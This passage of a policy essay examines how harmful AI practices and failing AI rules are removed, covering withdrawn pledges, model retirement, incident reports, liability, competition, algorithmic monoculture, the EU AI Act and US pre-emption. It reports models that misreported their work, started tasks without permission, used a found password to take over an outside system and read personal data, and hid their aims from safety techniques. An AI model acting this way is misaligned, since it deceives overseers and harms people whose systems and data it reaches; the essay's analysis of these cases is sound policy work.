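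Six months later Anthropic paused anyway, so a company can stop without having promised to. But it paused after its models had already done something wrong. A pledge matters most before any incident, when staff expect a danger but cannot yet point to damage, and the company's rivals are close behind. The new policy lets the company continue in roughly that situation.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

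OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The model wrote better than its predecessor and needed less help with long tasks, but it more often misreported what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes began tasks without asking permission. In this case, selection worked against harm despite the commercial cost, and the model was still unreleased in mid-November.

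OpenAI removed the version but kept its base model. It planned to give the base model more reinforcement learning and build other GPT-6 models from it, while studying what had caused the faults. This may be sensible, since a fault introduced in later training need not affect the base model. But it resembles closing a government agency and passing its work to a successor. Whether a harmful practice has ended depends on whether the researchers find the cause.

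Ordinary model retirement has even less to do with harm. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Companies retire old models because newer ones are better or cheaper to run, so retirement can remove a harmless old model and leave a harmful new one in use. It also doesn't remove copies that people have downloaded, such as those of GPT-2.

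### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports let many firms learn from one firm's mistake, although the reports alone don't remove harmful practices. Software security has a working system of this kind. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much of the web's software. Brotli's programmers had corrected the error in February without realising that it was a security risk, and had not issued a new version. After OpenAI reported the danger, the programmers released updates and published a record of the flaw, so that users could see which version to install.

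Reports about AI behaviour are less useful to outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic has notified the organisations its models affected. Anthropic's prospectus describes four models that reached outside systems during security tests because a testing partner had left internet access on. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, took control of a system and read someone's personal data. The Hindustan Times notes that the filing does not name the organisations or people involved, so outsiders cannot compare the company's account with the accounts of those involved.

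Even so, good practice has spread. Anthropic reviewed its own models after OpenAI's disclosure in July. By late October, OpenAI had cut some of its training off from the live internet, and Anthropic had done the same for some of its internal tests. This remedy was easy to copy because the failure was public and its cause was clear. Remedies for gradual harms are harder to spread, because a company that suspects its chatbot is slowly making people worse at judging evidence has no single event to report.

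### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability can tie the removal of a practice directly to the harm it causes, because the injured person brings the claim and the firm pays for the damage. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In November 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Other lawsuits and pressure from regulators also contributed, but the practice ended because people could name a victim and a company.

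Liability gives a firm too little incentive to prevent harm that would cost more than the firm can pay. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports an expected value of more than $1 trillion for the company. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. Liability would therefore give it about a fifth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

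Insurers can reduce harmful practices by making cover depend on precautions. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured and required owners to keep them in order. Insurers could set such conditions because boilers burst often enough to show which precautions worked. Advanced AI has no such record, and Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Insurers also have no reason to inspect risks they exclude, and in late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies.

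### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour dangerous AI. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and two colleagues say that AI already meets the conditions for natural selection. Many developers make many systems with different features. Rivals imitate the successful systems, which also become the basis for the next generation. Competition then determines which features become common.

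Natural selection often favours selfish traits, which help their carrier spread at others' expense, whether or not the carrier intends this. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI systems will be those able to deceive people and seek power. People may depend on AI too heavily to stop this process by the time they want to. Developers face the same pressure, since those that put safety second can move faster. Hendrycks thinks people can avoid this outcome if they are careful and relieve the pressure to compete.

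A figure published by OpenAI helps show how strong this pressure is. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore do a fifth more of that work with the same machines. If every company's computing power doubled each year, that would amount to a lead of about three months. This is enough to tempt a firm in a close race, but a single break-in could easily set it back by as much.

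The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select docile ones. Developers and customers likewise want AI systems that obey. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes.

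The disagreement depends largely on what developers can observe. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but dishonesty in a model can be harder to detect. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Keeping the models that look honest will produce honest models only as long as developers can tell them from dishonest ones. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the critics, because OpenAI did see the dishonesty and rejected a more capable model because of it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge supports Hendrycks, because it made the company's caution depend on the position of its competitors.

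### Many users, few models

Natural selection of the kind Hendrycks describes needs many variants, but a large share of AI products depend on a handful of models, so competition among thousands of independent lineages is unlikely. This dependence also leaves fewer alternatives to compare when something goes wrong, and it causes different products to make the same mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop.

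Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each user. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding while the rest are about equal. An algorithm overlooks her 10 per cent of the time, and a human recruiter 20 per cent of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm. But if both use it, she goes without a job 10 per cent of the time, whereas two recruiters who judge independently would both overlook her only 4 per cent of the time. This loss can occur without any unusual shock. The result depends on the recruiters' independence, and recruiters who share a prejudice will often overlook the same people.

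Being rejected everywhere harms a person more than being rejected once. If five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will reject about 3 qualified applicants in 10,000. If the employers use the same model in the same way, all five will reject 2,000 in 10,000. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether sharing parts of a system has this effect. Sharing training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. Sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results, which depended largely on how developers adapted the model to each task.

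Changing suppliers may not restore much variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so models that erred at random would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This matters for safety as well as hiring, because companies increasingly use one model to check another.

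Sharing an algorithm can also have benefits. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research by Peng and Garg in which a common algorithm helped applicants find a workable match, though it made outcomes more variable for those at high risk. The paper also describes work showing that many equally accurate models can exist for one task yet give different results for particular people. In such cases, employers could use different models without any of them having to accept a less accurate one.

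### Which harms get through

The mechanisms work best on harm that is visible, quick and traceable to one firm. The Hugging Face break-in had all three features, and OpenAI began changing its practices within days of learning that its agents were responsible. The Character.AI case had a known company and victims, but the harm developed over months of conversation, and the practice continued for another year after the first lawsuit. If five employers use the same model to reject an applicant, the applicant learns of each rejection quickly but has no way to see that the same model was involved.

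Almost nothing removes practices whose harm is both slow and shared. Suppose ten firms each cause $10 million of damage a year to public debate, and each could prevent its own share for $2 million. All ten should pay, but a firm that does gains nothing and has $2 million less to spend on competing. No victim can show which firm's chatbot misled them, customers can't tell which products do less damage, and a release test lasting weeks won't detect the effect.

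A company has to tell investors about harm that may cost them money. Damage that nobody can trace to the company probably won't cost them money, so disclosure to investors probably won't reveal it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

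Some slow harms can build up inside a single firm. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. According to CBS News, the company has warned that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". If the model that checks the work has inherited the same flaw, it may approve the error in each generation. Using an older model or another company's model as a second checker would help, but only where its mistakes differ from the first checker's.

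## What removes failing rules in AI regulation

A rule fails when it does not reduce the harm it targets, or when it costs more than the harm it prevents. A legislature can repeal, amend or postpone such a rule, a court can strike it down, and a higher level of government can override it. The four questions about company practices also apply to these rules, because a rule can disappear for reasons unrelated to whether it worked.

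American states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the technology trade group CCIA cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States would have had to repeal 131 AI laws that year to keep the total constant. But there were few AI laws to begin with, so this growth does not yet show that failing rules are accumulating.

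### How AI rules spread

Governments have so far chosen quite different rules. The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 bans a few uses of AI and places duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. China regulates AI services offered to the public, and since July 2026 its rules have covered chatbots that imitate human companions. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without a repeal.

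This variety is useful if governments copy the rules that work, and sometimes they do. The political scientist Craig Volden found in 2006 that American states, which had coverage figures to compare, tended to copy children's health insurance policies from states that had succeeded in covering more poor children.

AI rules have spread without a way to remove those that fail. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law still uses that threshold. The law also puts its heaviest duties on developers earning more than $500 million a year and generally allows 15 days to report serious incidents. Utah's HB 286 used all three figures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators were considering the bill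 when California's law was only weeks old, too early to know whether the figures worked.

States still have a good reason to copy one another's rules, since companies can comply with identical rules more cheaply. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, co-chairs a national group of state legislators who coordinate for this purpose. But when states copy one another, their agreement is not evidence that a rule is sound. In the sorting experiment, populations that could not see one another's scores also settled on the method that was easiest to pass on.

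A fixed computing threshold is also open to policy drift. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes an eighth as many, and the law would not cover the newer model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature has to make any change. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

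Rules on companion chatbots offer a better chance to learn from differences. California's SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. China's draft of December 2025 proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Researchers could compare the two intervals if both governments collected the same data on users' wellbeing. However, the South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents as the Chinese rules approached. Withdrawing a product ends any harm it does, but it also prevents researchers from learning whether a reminder would have been enough.

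### What drove each change

Governments had changed or dropped several AI rules by December 2026. One change responded to evidence of harm, but none was based on measuring whether an existing rule was working.

| Change in 2026 | What drove it | Was the old rule in force? |
|---|---|---|
| EU postpones high-risk duties | Missed deadlines, cost and lobbying | No |
| EU softens its staff-training duty | Cost, especially to small firms | Yes, for almost 18 months |
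| EU bans AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | Visible harm | There was no such ban |
| Colorado replaces its 2024 AI act | Cost, lobbying and lawsuits | No |
| Utah's HB 286 fails | White House opposition | It never passed |

The European changes came in a single amending law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and the AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have applied. The law delayed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

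The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards and late national authorities as the main reasons for delaying the duties. Standards turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into something a company can test. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the law required, so the delay had a real justification. Companies had also lobbied for it, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The missed deadlines showed that the preparations had failed but were not evidence of whether the duties themselves would fail.

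The staff-training duty had been in force since February 2025, so in principle its results were available. It required companies to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, and now requires only that they take measures to support this. As reasons for the change, the European Parliament and Council cite stakeholders' experience and data on the cost to smaller firms. They do not say whether employees had learned anything, which readers would need to know to judge whether the duty was worth its cost.

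The ban on sexual images came much closer to a correction based on evidence. In January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok were producing large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. By early March, the Council of the EU (2026) had collected member states' comments on a ban. Slovenia supported Spain's push for one but warned against duplicating existing laws. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. It applied from 2 December, less than a year after the scandal. As with company practices, the harm that brought a fast response was visible, quick and easy to trace.

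The amending law also takes machinery out of most of the AI Act, because makers of machinery containing AI faced overlapping requirements under the Act and machinery law. It instructs the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. If the Commission is late, as the standards bodies were, machinery will go without those requirements until the Commission adds them.

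Colorado's AI act was the first broad US state law against discrimination by AI systems. The state postponed it once, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that no court had yet ruled on lawsuits against the original from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had asked for amendments when he signed the original in 2024, and businesses had complained about its cost from the start. Because the original was replaced before it took effect, nobody can measure how much discrimination it would have prevented.

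Federal pressure works in a similar way. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. A state could lose this money whether or not its law was effective. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286 was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

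Courts remove rules that they find unlawful. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law requiring large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms. The conflict did not depend on whether the California law reduced deception.

### Four years to the first evaluation

Under the AI Act's detailed review clause, *Article 112*, the European Commission must check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, evaluate the Act's supervision and some of its coverage by 2 August 2028, and review the whole Act by August 2029. It must also assess enforcement separately by August 2031.

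The next table compares the first of these evaluations with the release of new models. It counts the main releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It leaves out previews, small versions and all other developers, so the true number of releases is higher.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | Models since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act | 0 |
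| 2 February 2025 | The first bans and the staff-training duty apply | 2 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing high-risk duties | 9 |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect | 18 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual images applies | 21 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to sensitive uses | – |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to products, and the first evaluation is due | About 35, at the same rate |

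That is a new model about every six weeks. Many releases make no difference to a rule. For example, a duty to test hiring software for bias makes as much sense for the thirty-fifth model as for the first. A rule that depends on what models can do, or on how much computing they need, becomes outdated much faster.

The postponement left the review dates unchanged, so the first evaluation is due on the day the duties for products begin, and only eight months after those for sensitive uses. Many systems will still be exempt, because a company that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties for it began can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason not to change a design, and the longer delay gives them more time to put exempt systems on the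 market.

The evaluation may also measure the wrong things. Article 112 requires the Commission to pay specific attention to the staff and money of national authorities, the fines they impose, the standards available and the number of firms entering the market. None of these shows how many people AI has harmed or protected. A country may impose no fines because its companies comply or because its inspectors do little. The Commission must consider effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, but it would need data from before and after the duties began to know what the duties had changed.

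Regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before selling it, could supply some evidence earlier. National authorities must report each year on what they learn, including any lessons for revising the Act. The amending law gave countries another year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes, and the European Commission planned one at EU level from 2028. A country that opens its sandbox at the deadline will not have to report until a year later, probably too late for the first evaluation. Firms also volunteer for sandboxes, so the results may not hold for firms that would rather avoid the regulator. In sectors such as machinery, the sandbox articles apply only once sectoral law has taken over the high-risk requirements, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

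The EU AI Act has no sunset clause, so it stays in force even if the Commission finds that it has failed. The Commission's power to update parts of the Act lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object. In 2026 the EU amended the Act without waiting for a formal review, before most of the evidence about its results could exist.

### Safeguards that seem to do nothing

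Removing rules faster is also risky, because a safeguard against rare disasters looks useless most of the time. Suppose a rule prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. If a government repeals the rule, there is a 92 per cent chance that the disaster will not happen in the next four years. A review then would probably find lower costs and no harm, even if the repeal was a mistake. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the rule is worth keeping as long as it costs less than $2 billion a year.

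The EU nearly removed a more ordinary safeguard. A company that decides its product poses no significant risk, even though it belongs to a high-risk field, must register that decision in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement to save companies work. The final law keeps it but asks for less information, which is a sensible compromise. Registration rarely prevents harm by itself, but it helps regulators and journalists find companies that have wrongly exempted themselves.

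Comparing countries can reveal otherwise invisible benefits. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because there was too little evidence that it was safe. If every country had refused it, her caution might have looked like pointless delay. The value of her caution became obvious because West Germany, Britain and many other countries had allowed the drug, and thousands of children were born with severe malformations.

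### One rulebook or fifty

Congress has repeatedly considered pre-emption, which would replace state AI laws with a national rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 two House members proposed a three-year version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing it. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). At the rate in the table above, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would release about 25 models in three years.

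The same two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill would also let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress would receive reports every six months on how the government used this power. These reviews would be much more frequent than the AI Act's, which follow a four-year cycle, but they would cover only this one power.

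Supporters of a national rule have a reasonable case. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters says he prefers clear, uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the panel that some state laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Such conflicts burden small firms most, and these firms may leave a state as a result. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate is much weaker evidence, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

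The argument against pre-emption is that a single rule for everybody leaves nothing to compare it with. But the states, which Fiefia calls "laboratories of democracy", are poor places to test rules on the largest models. New York will require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, and California usually allows 15 days. A company that investigates fast enough for New York will have the facts ready for California too, so it will probably act the same way in both states, and comparing them will reveal little about which deadline works better. Comparison is much more useful for rules on how employers, schools or hospitals use AI, because a hospital in Ohio does not have to follow the rules in Texas. Pre-emption limited to rules on developers would therefore prevent less learning than a freeze on all state AI laws.

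In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to set a minimum that would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. States could then test whether stricter rules do better, but no state could show that a lighter rule does just as well. It may also be hard to tell which law is stronger. If a state law requires faster incident reports and the federal law requires better audits, a court would have to decide whether the state law protects people more.

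The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected a comprehensive law within a year.

Congress could set national AI rules and still let states test alternatives. In the 1980s and 1990s, the federal government let states depart from national welfare rules, often on condition that they assign some families at random to the old rules and measure the difference. An AI law could offer states similar waivers from its rules on hiring software, each ending on a fixed date unless the results justify keeping it.
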